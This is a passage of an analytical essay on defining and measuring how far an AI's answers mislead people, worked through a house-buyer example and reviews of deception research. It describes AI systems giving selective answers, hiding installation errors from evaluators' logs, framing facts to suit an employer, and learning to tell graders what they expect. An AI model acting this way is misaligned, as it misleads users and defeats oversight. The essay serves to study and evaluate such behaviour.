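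Users who knew the bot might be sycophantic, and judged how sycophantic it was from its replies, did far better. Some still became 99 per cent confident in the false answer, and this happened significantly more often with bots that were sycophantic between 10 and 50 per cent of the time than with an impartial bot. Chandra and colleagues describe such users as still vulnerable. This is compatible with the averaging result, which allows for bad luck in single conversations. The result also averages over all the bots the user thought possible, so a user can do worse than the average with a particular bot.

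Knowing the likelihoods limits the chance of being badly misled. Francetich and Kreps show that if someone starts at 0.50 and knows the likelihoods, the chance of their belief in the truth falling to 0.01 is at most 15 per cent. The limit is tighter for a yes/no question. The evidence multiplies the odds on the false answer by a factor that averages at most 1 when that answer is false, so the chance that the odds ever climb from evens to 99 to 1 is at most 1 in 99. This protection applies to the informed users on average over the bots they thought possible, but not to the naive users.

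Few people know an AI system's strategy in the sense the proof requires, so the guarantee is weakest for the receivers who need it most. The strategy can change with each new version, and a person who asks about one house sees too few replies to learn it.

### Sobel's objections

Sobel considers the prior as a benchmark for deception and rejects it, partly because it can count a message as deceptive even when the receiver's belief doesn't depend on the message. For example, a buyer who distrusts any AI supplied by an estate agent might move from 0.30 to 0.50 whatever the AI replies. If the house is dry, every possible reply scores +0.336. It seems odd to call a reply misleading when any other reply would have left the buyer with the same belief.

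The best answer is that the conversation made a difference even if the wording didn't, because the buyer was closer to the truth before asking. The oddity also doesn't distort comparisons between replies. It adds the same 0.336 to every reply's score, so it doesn't push an AI trained on that score toward any particular reply.

The objection is stronger if the buyer's belief changed for an unrelated reason, such as a neighbour's remark while the AI was writing its reply. The evaluator should then replace the earlier belief with the one the buyer would now hold without the reply. A control group of buyers who get no reply can be used to estimate it. But Sobel points out that silence can also change beliefs. A buyer who asks about damp and hears nothing may well suspect the worst, so the evaluator has to decide whether the control group asks the question.

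Sobel also objects that the sender sometimes can't avoid deceiving. Suppose the house is dry and the buyer hears any reassurance as a cover-up. "It's dry" raises the buyer's probability that the house is damp from 0.30 to 0.40, "I'm not sure" raises it to 0.45, and "it's damp" raises it to 0.70. Every answer leaves the buyer less accurate, including the truth, which scores +0.154.

The averaging result shows that this problem can arise only for a receiver who misjudges the sender. For a receiver who knows the sender's strategy, the average gain in each state is never negative, so at least one of the messages the sender uses in that state must leave the receiver no worse off. Sobel also notes that his cases require out-of-equilibrium behaviour. When the problem does arise, the buyer is worse off, and a score of +0.154 describes that correctly. It would be unfair to read the score as blame,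 because the AI chose the least harmful answer it had. Under Sobel's own definition, which compares a message with the other messages available, the AI would not be at fault.

### When the prior is badly wrong

The more serious weakness is that almost any message looks good when the receiver starts with a very inaccurate belief. Suppose a brochure has convinced the buyer that damp is very unlikely, with a credence of 0.05, but the house has damp. The AI gives an evasive reply that raises the credence to 0.10. Measured against the truth, this reply scores −0.693, so it counts as more helpful than the candid answer to the original buyer, which scored −0.511. Yet a buyer with a credence of 0.10 still skips the survey and loses £2,000. The reply also counts as helpful when measured against the AI's own belief (−0.394) or the evidence (−0.544).

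If the AI caused the bad prior, the evaluator only has to start measuring before the AI's first message. Scores measured against the prior add up over a conversation, because each message starts from the belief left by the previous one. An AI that first lowers the buyer's belief from 0.30 to 0.05 scores +1.792, and its later evasive reply, which raises the belief to 0.10, scores −0.693, for a total of +1.099. Moving the buyer from 0.30 to 0.10 in one step gives the same score, so the AI gains nothing by doing harm first and then repairing a little of it.

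Using a belief from further back doesn't help when somebody else wrote the brochure. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) describes a set of definitions of deception, based on work by the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan, that includes causing a listener to continue believing something false. Suppose the buyer, whose credence is 0.05, was about to ring a neighbour who would have raised it to 0.60, and the AI's reassurance persuades them not to bother. The reassurance scores 0 against the buyer's earlier belief but +2.485 against what they would have believed without it. This is another reason to use the belief without the message whenever an evaluator can estimate it.

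If the buyer has no neighbour to ring, they would have stayed at 0.05 without the AI too. A reassuring reply that keeps them at 0.05 scores 0 on either version, even though the AI thinks damp is more likely than not and could have told them so in a sentence. To count that as a loss, the evaluator has to compare the buyer's belief with the belief a better answer would have produced.

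## The belief a candid answer would have produced as the benchmark

In the damp house example, a candid answer would have raised the buyer's credence in damp from 0.30 to 0.50, two-thirds of the way to the AI's credence of 0.60. If the buyer who had read the brochure also moved two-thirds of the way, a candid answer would have raised their credence from 0.05 to 0.417. A reassuring reply that keeps it at 0.05 scores 0 against their earlier belief but, if the house has damp, +2.120 against the belief a candid answer would have produced. On this view, a message misleads if the sender could have said something that left the receiver better informed.

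For the original buyer, the score is the harm the selective answer did plus the help a candid answer would have given.

| Target | Harm done | Help withheld | Score against the candid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth (damp) | 0.405 | 0.511 | +0.916 |
| The AI's own belief | 0.190 | 0.172 | +0.362 |
| What the evidence supports | 0.298 | 0.341 | +0.639 |

About half of each total comes from withheld help, which the score omits if the benchmark is the buyer's earlier belief. If the house is dry, the score in the top row becomes −0.470, because the candid answer would have moved the buyer away from the truth.

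### Sobel's definitions

Sobel compares the belief that a message produces with the beliefs that the sender's other possible messages would have produced. Write μ(· | m) for the receiver's credences after message m, and θ for the true state. The message m is deceptive if there is another message n, with μ(θ | n) above zero, such that:

μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is some set of credences that assigns the true state zero probability. So m produces the belief that n would have produced, diluted with a completely false one.

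The message is strongly deceptive if n would have produced a different belief that satisfies:

μ(· | n) = p μ(· | m) + (1 − p) I(· | θ)

I(· | θ) stands for certainty in the true state. In this case, the better belief is a weighted average of the worse belief and that certainty.

Sobel's basic model assumes that the sender knows the state, but the calculation uses only the receiver's beliefs. When the house has damp, the selective answer leaves the buyer with a credence of 0.20 in damp and 0.80 in no damp, or (0.20, 0.80), whereas the candid answer would have left (0.50, 0.50). The selective answer is deceptive with p = 0.4, since 0.4 × (0.50, 0.50) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.20, 0.80). It is also strongly deceptive with p = 0.625, since 0.625 × (0.20, 0.80) + 0.375 × (1, 0) = (0.50, 0.50). With two states, the definitions always agree, and a message meets both exactly when it leaves the receiver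 with a lower credence in the true state than another message would have.

Deception and strong deception can differ when there are more than two states. Suppose the damp comes from a leaking pipe, and a candid answer would give the buyer credences of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) in a pipe, a gutter and groundwater. Another reply produces (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Sobel proves that a message is deceptive if, compared with some alternative, it shrinks the credence in the true state by at least as large a factor as any other credence. This reply halves the credence in the pipe, cuts the credence in the gutter by a third and doubles the credence in groundwater, so it is deceptive. It isn't strongly deceptive, which would require the two false causes to keep the same ratio to each other.

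In his later talk on damage and deception, Sobel adds a version based on KL divergence. A message is KL-deceptive if another message would have produced a higher probability for the true state. This definition uses the log score, with the truth as the target and the best available message as the comparison point. It covers more messages than the original definition. For example, a reply that produced (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) would be KL-deceptive compared with the candid answer but not deceptive in the original sense, because credence in the gutter, the false hypothesis, fell by more than credence in the pipe.

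### What a sender can avoid

If there are finitely many messages, the sender can always avoid deceiving by picking, in each state, the message that gives the receiver the highest credence in the truth. A message deceives only if some alternative would have produced a higher credence in the truth, and in this case no alternative would. Even with the suspicious buyer who hears every reassurance as a cover-up, the AI can avoid deceiving by saying "it's dry", which scores 0.

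Sobel also shows that a sender cannot deceive a receiver who ignores what the sender says. Every message leaves such a receiver with the same belief, so no other message would have led to a better one. Sobel considers both properties essential to any notion of deception.

The result about ignored senders means that if an AI has lied so often that buyers stop listening, its next lie scores 0, even though those buyers would be much better informed if the AI had been honest all along. To count this loss, an evaluator has to compare the AI's whole policy with a different one, including the trust that each would have earned.

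A receiver who understands the sender perfectly can still be deceived under Sobel's definition. For example, Eilat and Neeman's "go" message leaves the receiver with a correct credence of 1/2 in each state. But in the bad state, the sender could have sent the other message, which would have revealed the truth. Compared with the belief that message would have produced, "go" misleads by 0.693.

### Deception and damage

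Sobel distinguishes deception from damage. A message damages the receiver if another message would have led them to an action that turned out better in the actual state. If a house has damp, a buyer who puts the probability of damp at 0.20 skips the £500 survey and loses £2,000, while a buyer who puts it at 0.50 orders the survey, so the selective answer does £1,500 of damage.

For questions with more than two answers, the link between deception and damage depends on what the receiver is deciding. Suppose the buyer with the leaking pipe must hire a plumber, a roofer or a drainage firm, and only the right one can fix the problem. They hire the plumber after the candid answer, but the drainage firm after the deceptive reply. For decisions like this, where people need to match their action to the true state, Sobel proves that one belief is more deceptive than another under his original definition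 if and only if it never leads to a better result and sometimes leads to a worse one.

The same reply could help a buyer who faces a different decision. Suppose the buyer only has to decide whether to lift the floor, which would expose either a leaking pipe or groundwater. Lifting it is worthwhile if the buyer's combined credence in the two is above 0.75. The candid answer leaves that credence at 0.70, so the buyer leaves the floor alone. The deceptive reply raises it to 0.80, so the buyer lifts the floor and finds the leak.

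Strong deception rules out such lucky results because it never helps a receiver who acts on their beliefs, whatever their preferences, and it harms some receivers. But few messages meet that definition when there are many possible states. Sobel concludes that the proper definition depends on what the receiver is deciding: whether to buy, which product to buy, or how much to buy. An evaluator who knows the decision should measure the harm directly, and otherwise can use the log score as a rough guide.

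### Which better answer?

Sobel's definition allows a comparison with any available message, including the one that would bring the receiver closest to the truth. Suppose the buyer moves two-thirds of the way to whatever probability the AI states. If the house has damp, the AI brings the buyer closest to the truth by saying that it is certain, which leaves the buyer's belief at 0.767. By that standard, even the candid answer misleads by 0.427. The standard is also too demanding for an AI that is only 60 per cent sure, since it can't know that claiming certainty would bring the buyer closest to the truth.

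Another option is a literal statement of everything relevant. An evaluator can specify its content without predicting how the buyer will react, but a very long answer may inform the buyer badly. A buyer who received ten pages on stains, neighbouring houses and building methods might skim them and end with a belief of 0.35. The selective answer would then look less misleading than it should. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a PhD student who spends an entire hour-long meeting explaining the past week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The supervisor learns more about the week but would have preferred a fifteen-minute summary.

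Using the best answer of equal length as the benchmark avoids this problem. In about as many words as the AI used on the kitchen and bathrooms, it could have said that the stains in the photographs suggest damp, which might have left the buyer at 0.45. This comparison distinguishes a poor choice of content from brevity. It suits cases where the user asked for a short answer, but it may be too lenient where the AI chose to be brief, because the AI could make the benchmark easier to meet by saying almost nothing.

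An evaluator can also use a reference system's answer as the benchmark. Suppose another AI weighs the same evidence correctly and reports a probability of 0.80. The buyer's belief would then end at 0.633. Anyone can rerun the comparison, but the reference system's faults affect the score. If its answer were so evasive that it left the buyer's belief at 0.15, the selective answer would count as helpful when the house is damp.

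The table gives the selective answer's score against each alternative. In the row for the most accuracy-inducing message, that alternative is whichever message brings the buyer closest to the target.

| Alternative answer | Buyer's credence | Against the truth (damp) | Against the AI's belief | Against the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid statement of belief and uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.916 | 0.362 | 0.639 |
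| Most accuracy-inducing message | 0.767, or 0.60 for the AI's belief | 1.344 | 0.382 | 0.829 |
| Everything relevant | 0.35 | 0.560 | 0.253 | 0.406 |
| Best answer of equal length | 0.45 | 0.811 | 0.337 | 0.574 |
| Reference system | 0.633 | 1.153 | 0.380 | 0.766 |

All of these scores are positive, so the selective answer misled the buyer under every choice, and only the measured amount changes. The candid statement seems the best default because it is short enough to read, the AI can produce it without guessing at the buyer's psychology, and an evaluator can check whether a given text qualifies.

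### When an overstatement informs better

The message that leaves a listener with the most accurate belief may not be the candid one. The AI's credence in damp is 0.60, but saying so leaves this distrustful buyer at 0.50. If the AI claimed to be 75 per cent sure, the buyer would end at exactly 0.60. With the AI's belief as the target, the overstatement scores −0.020 relative to the candid answer, meaning that it leaves the buyer slightly better informed about the damp. However, it misinforms the buyer about what the AI believes, which is scored as a separate proposition.

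A small gain of this kind is a poor reason to train an AI to exaggerate. A buyer who took the 75 per cent literally would end at 0.75 and be misled by 0.054. If the AI had stated its actual credence, they would have ended at 0.60. Buyers who noticed the habit would discount the AI's claims more heavily, so it would have to exaggerate further to have the same effect. It would still deceive any buyers who took its claims at face value, though not those who discounted them correctly, like the buyers in Sobel's example of exaggerating sellers.

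Sobel gives a better excuse for a strictly false statement. Two states are equally likely at first, the sender has good but imperfect evidence, and the sender can say only "state one", "state two" or "one or the other". If the evidence makes state one 90 per cent likely, "one or the other" is true but leaves the receiver's belief in state one at 50 per cent. "State one" overstates what the sender knows, but a receiver who understands how the sender uses the phrase raises that belief to 90 per cent, and their expected log loss falls from 0.693 to 0.325. Both parties may prefer that the sender say "state one".

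As Sobel points out, the problem disappears if the language allows statements of probability. An AI that writes ordinary English rarely has this excuse because it can say "probably", but a system that can only answer yes or no may often have it. The candid answer for such a system should be the most informative use of the words it has, with the receiver told in advance what they mean.

### Comparing one policy with another

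Lang and colleagues apply a similar idea to an AI's whole policy, its rule for choosing actions. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's judgments of its behaviour, when those people see only part of what the AI did. In their main example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log the evaluator reads, leaving no trace there of a failed installation.

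For each course of events s, let G(s) be its true value and G_obs(s) the value that the evaluator expects after seeing their part of it. The overestimation error is:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

Averaging this over everything that might happen under a policy π gives Ē⁺(π). Write J_obs(π) for the average value that the evaluator perceives. The policy shows "deceptive inflation" relative to a reference policy π_ref if:

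Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref)

The AI must therefore make the evaluator overestimate its results by more than the reference policy would, and also look better as a result.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. For the user, a success is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, a failure with a hidden error is worth −5, and not trying is worth 0. An evaluator who sees nothing in the log thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80 per cent chance that it never tried, so they expect a value of −1.

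| Policy | True average value | Value the evaluator perceives | Average overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Don't install | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Training on the evaluator's judgments favours hiding errors, although showing them is better for the user. With these numbers, training stops favouring hiding them only when an evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a more than 80 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure.

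The paper also defines "overjustification", in which an AI reduces underestimation in a way that makes results worse, as the PhD student does. It then proves that, if what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Each is judged relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best to the evaluator.

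This defines the reference policy's role precisely, but the result is harder to interpret than a comparison between two replies. The reference policy may take different actions as well as give different information, so a higher overestimation error can partly reflect worse events. Matching the reference also doesn't mean that the evaluator is well informed, because Lang and colleagues show that even an optimal policy can leave the evaluator overestimating. Nobody has a provably optimal policy for an AI that answers questions about houses, so an evaluator would have to substitute something available, such as the same AI with different instructions.

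### Control answers from the same model

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) makes that substitution. Each of its 160 scenarios describes someone facing a decision, with three facts in favour of an option and three against. A model writes one summary under neutral instructions and another as, for example, an enrolment specialist whose employer wants more families to join a health plan. The facts, their order and the request stay the same. The neutral summary shows how the model would normally present these facts, so the comparison doesn't penalize it for its usual style.

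In one pair, both summaries mention all six facts. The neutral one gives the plan's annual out-of-pocket limit as $8,900, while the other calls it "just $8,900" and describes the plan's refusal to cover most out-of-network care as an "emergency safety net".

The table shows how much each feature changed on average across 12 model configurations. The features have different scales, so the changes are only roughly comparable.

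| Feature | What a positive change means | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The summary includes relatively more of the favourable facts | 0.006 |
| Emphasis | Favourable facts get a larger share of the text | 0.056 |
| Ordering | Favourable facts come before adverse ones more often | 0.106 |
| Specificity | The summary drops more of the numbers | 0.016 |
| Framing | The wording favours the institution's goal | 0.202 |

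The models included 99.6 per cent of adverse facts under neutral instructions and 98.5 per cent when given an institutional goal, so a check for omissions would have missed most of the effect. The shift in framing was statistically significant for all 12 configurations, and the shift in ordering was significant for 11.

These scores describe the text rather than anyone's belief, so the researchers also asked two people to compare the summaries without knowing which was which. They picked the goal-driven summary as giving a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted in 56 per cent of judgments on the 25 highest-scoring pairs, and in 14 per cent on the 25 lowest-scoring pairs. That is fair evidence that the score tracks something misleading, but in the other 44 per cent of judgments on the highest-scoring pairs, they picked the neutral summary or neither.

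A new instruction can change what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a model that is told to adopt another identity and might then believe it has that identity. If it did, a difference between its answers with and without the instruction would not show that either answer was insincere. *JANUS* largely avoids this problem by supplying the facts.

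*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) has four models send 12,000 messages as advisers, under instructions that are neutral, that tell them to maximize their own payoff, or that stress accuracy and honesty. It adds a useful check by including trials in which the adviser's interests exactly match the receiver's. The adviser has no reason to distort its message in these trials, so any inaccuracy must have another cause.

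A control labeled honest may only avoid false statements, so the label doesn't make it a good control. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), telling models to give only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to spread conspiracy beliefs. But the AI in the damp house also said nothing false, so accuracy alone doesn't guarantee a candid comparison.

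### Estimating a belief nobody held

Nobody can observe the belief a candid answer would have produced in an individual buyer who received the selective answer instead. Showing them the candid answer afterwards doesn't help much, because the selective answer has already reassured them, and they may also realize that the AI was evasive.

Randomly giving some buyers the selective answer and others the candid one makes it possible to measure the average score without any buyer hearing both. The score is the difference between two divergences, each of which depends on the buyer's belief after only one of the answers. The average score therefore equals the average divergence in the group that got the selective answer minus the average in the group that got the candid one.

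The evaluator must average the divergences rather than the credences. Suppose half of the candid group end at 0.30 and half at 0.70. Their average credence is 0.50, but if the house has damp, their average log score is 0.780, while someone at 0.50 would score 0.693. If log scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.80, a difference of 0.916 between the group averages would be two standard errors above zero with about seven buyers per group. A difference of 0.05 would need about 2,000 per group.

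Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomized trial of this general kind with 233 people. Participants discussed hypothetical decisions with either a neutral agent that tried to benefit them or a manipulative agent with a hidden aim. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, 42.3 per cent of those who talked to the basic manipulative agent switched to a harmful option, compared with 12.8 per cent of those who talked to the neutral agent. Attributing the whole 42.3 per cent to manipulation would therefore overstate its effect. With the neutral agent, 28.2 per cent switched to the best option, compared with 11.7 per cent with the manipulative one. Comparing people's final choices only with their starting preferences would miss the help that the manipulative agent's group went without. For financial decisions,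 the abstract and results section give different figures, but the gap in harmful switches is at least 26 percentage points in both.

The choice of control matters even in a large experiment. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026) studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They recorded people's beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after they talked to an AI or, in the control group, read information cards that deliberately favoured one side. The comparison measures whether the AI changed minds more than one-sided cards did, so the difference would be zero if both misled people equally.

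Even with randomization, an answer that misled half the buyers and helped the rest could average a score of zero. The experiment also holds the AI's reputation fixed. Buyers discount its stated 60 per cent to 0.50 because they don't fully trust it, but they might learn to accept the figure if the AI were always candid. The selective answer's score against the truth would then rise from 0.916 to 1.099. Estimating that effect would require giving different groups different AIs for long enough that each group learned how far to trust its own.

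### When every answer could have been better

The benchmark can also seem too strict, since hardly any answer is the best one possible. Sobel concedes that his definition may permit "too much" deception, because for most messages many beliefs would count as better. Comparing a message with one specified candid answer avoids much of this problem, since a message that informs the buyer as well as the candid answer scores 0. But small differences remain, and an evaluator who called every positive score misleading would apply that label to a reply for one slightly clumsy sentence.

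One remedy is a materiality threshold, which ignores differences too small to matter. A threshold on the log score is simple, but it can ignore a difference that changes the buyer's decision. Suppose the evaluator ignores anything below 0.10, and a reply leaves the buyer with a 0.24 probability of damp when a candid answer would have left them at 0.26. If the house has damp, the difference in log score is only 0.080, so the evaluator ignores it. But the buyer orders a survey only above 0.25, so they skip it and lose £1,500 more than they would have after a candid answer. A threshold can also count a difference that doesn't affect the decision. A buyer left at 0.50 rather than 0.767 is worse off by 0.427 on the log score but orders the survey either way.

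When the evaluator knows the buyer's decision, it is better to base the threshold on that decision, much as the Federal Trade Commission requires a material impact. But the evaluator can't rely on one decision for an AI that serves many people. For example, if the survey cost £1,300, a buyer would order it only if their belief was above 0.65, and the difference between 0.50 and 0.767 would then matter. The evaluator could instead average the damage over the decisions that buyers commonly face.

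Any threshold should apply to the whole conversation. If each of ten replies caused the buyer a loss of 0.09, each would fall below a threshold of 0.10, but the total loss would be 0.90, almost as much as the selective answer causes when the house is damp.

A threshold doesn't help if the candid answer is wrong. The AI that never saw any repair histories has a credence in damp of 0.10. If it said so, the buyer's credence would fall from 0.30 to 0.167, below the 0.20 that the selective answer produced. If the house has damp, the selective answer would leave the buyer better off.

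## When the sender is mistaken

A candid answer is only as accurate as the belief it reports. In the damp-house example so far, the AI has underrated the evidence but still thought damp more likely than not. Suppose instead that it mistakes the stains for marks left by recent damp-proofing, settles on a credence of 0.10, and openly says so. As before, the house has damp, and the stains and the damp next door support a credence of 0.80. This buyer trusts the AI a little more than the earlier one did and moves three-quarters of the way to its figure, from 0.30 to 0.15.

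| Target | Buyer's distance before | After the mistaken answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1.204 | 1.897 | +0.693 |
| What the evidence supports | 0.534 | 1.050 | +0.516 |
| The AI's own belief | 0.116 | 0.011 | −0.105 |

The answer misled the buyer if the target is the truth or the evidence, and helped them if the target is the AI's own belief. Like the selective answer, it also led them to skip the survey and lose £2,000.

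If the benchmark is the belief a candid answer would have produced, the score is 0 for every target, because the mistaken answer was itself candid. An evaluator could instead use the answer of a reference system that weighs the evidence correctly and reports 0.80. That answer would have left the buyer at 0.675, and with the evidence as the target, the mistaken answer misled them by 1.011. This comparison counts the mistake but no longer measures candour alone, so an AI that misreads photographs can get the same score as one that lies about them.

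### Error and transmission

The buyer's distance from the evidence has two parts: the AI's own error, and whatever happened between the AI's belief and the buyer's. Write f(x) for the credence in state x that the evidence supports, q(x) for the sender's credence and r(x) for the receiver's credence after the message. Since f/r = (f/q) × (q/r), and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

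D(f, r) = Σ f(x) ln [f(x)/r(x)] = Σ f(x) ln [f(x)/q(x)] + Σ f(x) ln [q(x)/r(x)]

The first sum on the right is the divergence of the sender's belief from the evidence, so:

D(f, r) = D(f, q) + Σ f(x) ln [q(x)/r(x)]

D(f, q) is the sender's error. The remaining sum is the transmission term, which is how much further from the evidence the receiver ended than the sender was. For the mistaken answer:

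- Error: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.363
- Transmission: 0.8 ln(0.1/0.15) + 0.2 ln(0.9/0.85) = −0.313
- Total: 1.050

Transmission is negative because the buyer didn't fully believe the AI, which offset part of the AI's error. For the original selective answer, the buyer's distance from the evidence is 0.832, of which 0.092 is the AI's own error and 0.740 is transmission. That AI was nearly right, and almost nine-tenths of the distance arose after it had formed its belief.

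Of the 0.740, 0.639 is the effect of giving the selective answer instead of the candid one. The other 0.101 arises because the original buyer also discounted what the AI said. Even a candid answer would have left that buyer at 0.50, which is 0.101 further from the evidence than the AI was. Distrust hurt this buyer because the AI was nearly right, though it helped the buyer whose AI was badly wrong.

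Subtracting the buyer's distance at the prior shows how much adopting each AI's belief would have helped or hurt them. The original AI's credence would have brought the buyer 0.443 closer to the evidence than they started, but the selective answer left them 0.298 further away. Adopting the mistaken AI's credence would have taken them 0.829 further away, and distrust reduced this to 0.516.

The transmission term weights each state by f, whereas the divergence between sender and receiver, D(q, r), weights it by q. For the mistaken answer, D(q, r) is 0.011, and adding it to the error gives 1.374, which is too high. So even to calculate transmission, an evaluator needs to know what the evidence supports, and faces the difficulties of choosing a prior and a body of evidence. The split also fails if the sender is certain of something the evidence leaves open, because the error is then infinite.

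### Two ways to be honestly wrong

Friedl and colleagues distinguish honesty from truthfulness using two causal influence diagrams, graphs of the same kind as structural causal games. One diagram, the objective model, represents how the environment works, and the other, the subjective model, represents how the agent believes it works. An answer about a variable is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the subjective model, given what the agent has observed.

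They assume that the two models contain the same variables and that the agent is right about what it observes. A mistake can then come only from missing information or from a faulty inference. The AI in the damp house sees the stains accurately but is wrong about what causes stains like these.

Their two football referees each make one of these mistakes. The unlucky referee has an accurate model but lacks information, because his linesmen's report doesn't settle whether the player is offside. The suspicious referee has the information, but his subjective model has no arrow from the player's position to the linesmen's report, so he disregards the report.

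The log score can be divided in the same way. In the true state, it is the sum of the uncertainty the evidence left (−ln f), the sender's error (ln(f/q)) and the effect of transmission (ln(q/r)). In the table, the spectator again adopts each referee's credence in offside (0.99 and 0.90), and both houses have damp.

| Case | Left open by the evidence | Sender's error | Transmission | Receiver's log score |
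|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky referee | 4.605 | 0 | 0 | 4.605 |
| Suspicious referee | 0 | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |
| Mistaken AI, candid answer | 0.223 | 2.079 | −0.405 | 1.897 |
| Original AI, selective answer | 0.223 | 0.288 | 1.099 | 1.609 |

The mistaken AI's error is 2.079 in a damp house and −1.504 in a dry one. Of the houses with this evidence, 80 per cent have damp, so the average error is the 1.363 calculated above.

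Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide under two conditions. First, the agent must be "in a position to correctly guess", which means that, whatever it observes, one answer is objectively the most likely and is almost always true. They show that this holds only if the agent's observations give the true answer a probability of 1. Second, the agent must be capable enough that its expected payoff stays close to the best possible however the environment shifts. Its subjective model is then close enough to the objective one that its credence in the true answer exceeds 1/2. Its best guess is therefore always right, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. For a yes/no question, the two conditions mean that the evidence settles the answer and the sender's error is below ln 2, or 0.693.

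No AI could meet the condition on information in the damp house example, because one in five houses with this evidence is dry. A perfect reasoner would honestly say that those dry houses had damp. Greater capability can't supply missing information, so when a very capable system honestly says something false, the cause is more likely to be thin evidence than poor reasoning.

The proof also assumes that the agent's answer affects its payoff only directly. When an AI earns commission, its answer affects its payoff through the buyer's decision, so the result as stated doesn't apply. Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension to such cases.

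Even when honest answers are often wrong, rewarding true ones can encourage honesty. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call after the match and the referee earns a point for each correct one. He does best by always making the call he thinks most likely to be correct, which is the honest one. But Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, a fully capable agent will give the answer the evaluator expects, even when it believes something else. For example, if the surveyors who grade an AI always miss damp behind new plaster, the AI will learn from their grades to say that there is none. Someone who later finds the damp could easily take the AI's answer for an honest mistake.

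### Telling the truth by accident

A mistaken sender can also try to mislead and fail. Sartre's prisoner thinks his comrade is hiding with cousins, so he sends the guards to the cemetery, where the comrade happens to be. The prisoner has a credence of 0.05 in the cemetery, so his log score is 2.996. The guards end with a credence of 0.60 and score 0.511, so transmission is −2.485.

Transmission is negative in the prisoner's case, as it was for the buyer who distrusted a candid AI, but for a different reason. The prisoner was steering the guards away from his own belief, which was wrong. A negative transmission term means only that the receiver ended up better informed than the sender, so it is not evidence that the sender acted in good faith.

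Most people would probably still call the prisoner a liar. Sobel describes a study by the linguists Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. The four stories people most often classed as lies were those in which the speaker believed the statement was false. This is good evidence about how people use the word "lie", but it doesn't show that the guards were misled.

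The original selective answer can also help the buyer by accident. If the house is dry, the answer improves the buyer's log score from 0.357 to 0.223, but it still counts as misleading when measured against the AI's belief or the evidence.

The evidence benchmark detects this failed attempt to mislead because the AI had read its evidence roughly correctly, but it would miss an attempt by an AI that had misread its evidence. Suppose the mistaken AI, whose credence in damp is 0.10, secretly works for a rival bidder and wants to scare the buyer off. It says that the house almost certainly has damp, and the buyer's credence rises from 0.30 to 0.70. If the house has damp, this lie counts as helpful measured from either the truth (−0.847) or the evidence (−0.508). It counts as misleading only when measured from the AI's own belief, where it scores +0.678.

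This is the best argument for recording the sender's belief even when the evidence is the main target. The buyer is better informed, and a measure of the message's effect on the buyer should show that. But an AI that misreads a photograph and then lies about it will do harm as soon as it reads one correctly, so anyone deciding whether to keep using it also needs the +0.678.

### Does it matter that the error was honest?

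There is a strong case that the difference doesn't matter to the buyer, because the candid mistake and the selective answer both cost them the survey and £2,000. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence, in which a system fails to form accurate beliefs, but treats untrue statements as directly harmful in either case. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines deception as output that systematically produces or maintains false beliefs. Under this definition, an invented citation counts as deceptive even if the model had no aim in giving it. A single misread photograph might not count, because the effect has to be systematic, but a habit of misreading damp stains would.

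Shi and colleagues argue that the cause of a misleading message matters because it determines the remedy. They imagine a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it as a treatment for anxiety. The model may lack better information. It may have encountered unfavourable evidence but learned in training to agree with users because agreement earns approval. Or it may be pursuing a goal that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. Better training signals and calibration can correct the first two problems, but in the third case developers need to constrain the model's goals. Shi and colleagues also argue that goal-directed deception becomes more dangerous as a model's capabilities grow, whereas the other failures stay within the limits of what training produced.

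Knowing whether the AI is mistaken or lying is also of some use to the buyer. If it is honestly mistaken, asking how it explains the stains or showing it a surveyor's note may well lead it to correct itself. If it is lying, it may only respond with better lies. But the buyer sees only the reply, and usually can't tell which is the case.

A developer can at least test whether the AI is honestly mistaken by asking it again when it has nothing to gain from its answer, as Ren and colleagues do. An AI that honestly misreads stains will report 0.10 both times, while one that knew better may give a higher figure the second time.

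But passing this test doesn't make an error innocent, because somebody may have wanted the AI to make it. *Honesty and Its Limits* gives the example of Cooper, a detective who needs to get past a flat-earth society's lie detector. He takes a pill that makes him believe for one evening that the earth is flat, and then sincerely says so. The paper treats his statement as honest on its own but part of a dishonest plan. A firm that trained its AI to mistake damp stains for damp-proofing would be doing much the same. The whole gap between the AI's belief and the evidence would count as the sender's error, just as it would for an innocent mistake. An evaluator who separates error from transmission can see where the buyer's belief went wrong, but still has to find out why.

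We can therefore judge the harm to the buyer without asking whether the error was honest, but it makes sense for developers to ask this when deciding what to fix. Otherwise, they may spend their effort giving an AI information about damp that it already has.

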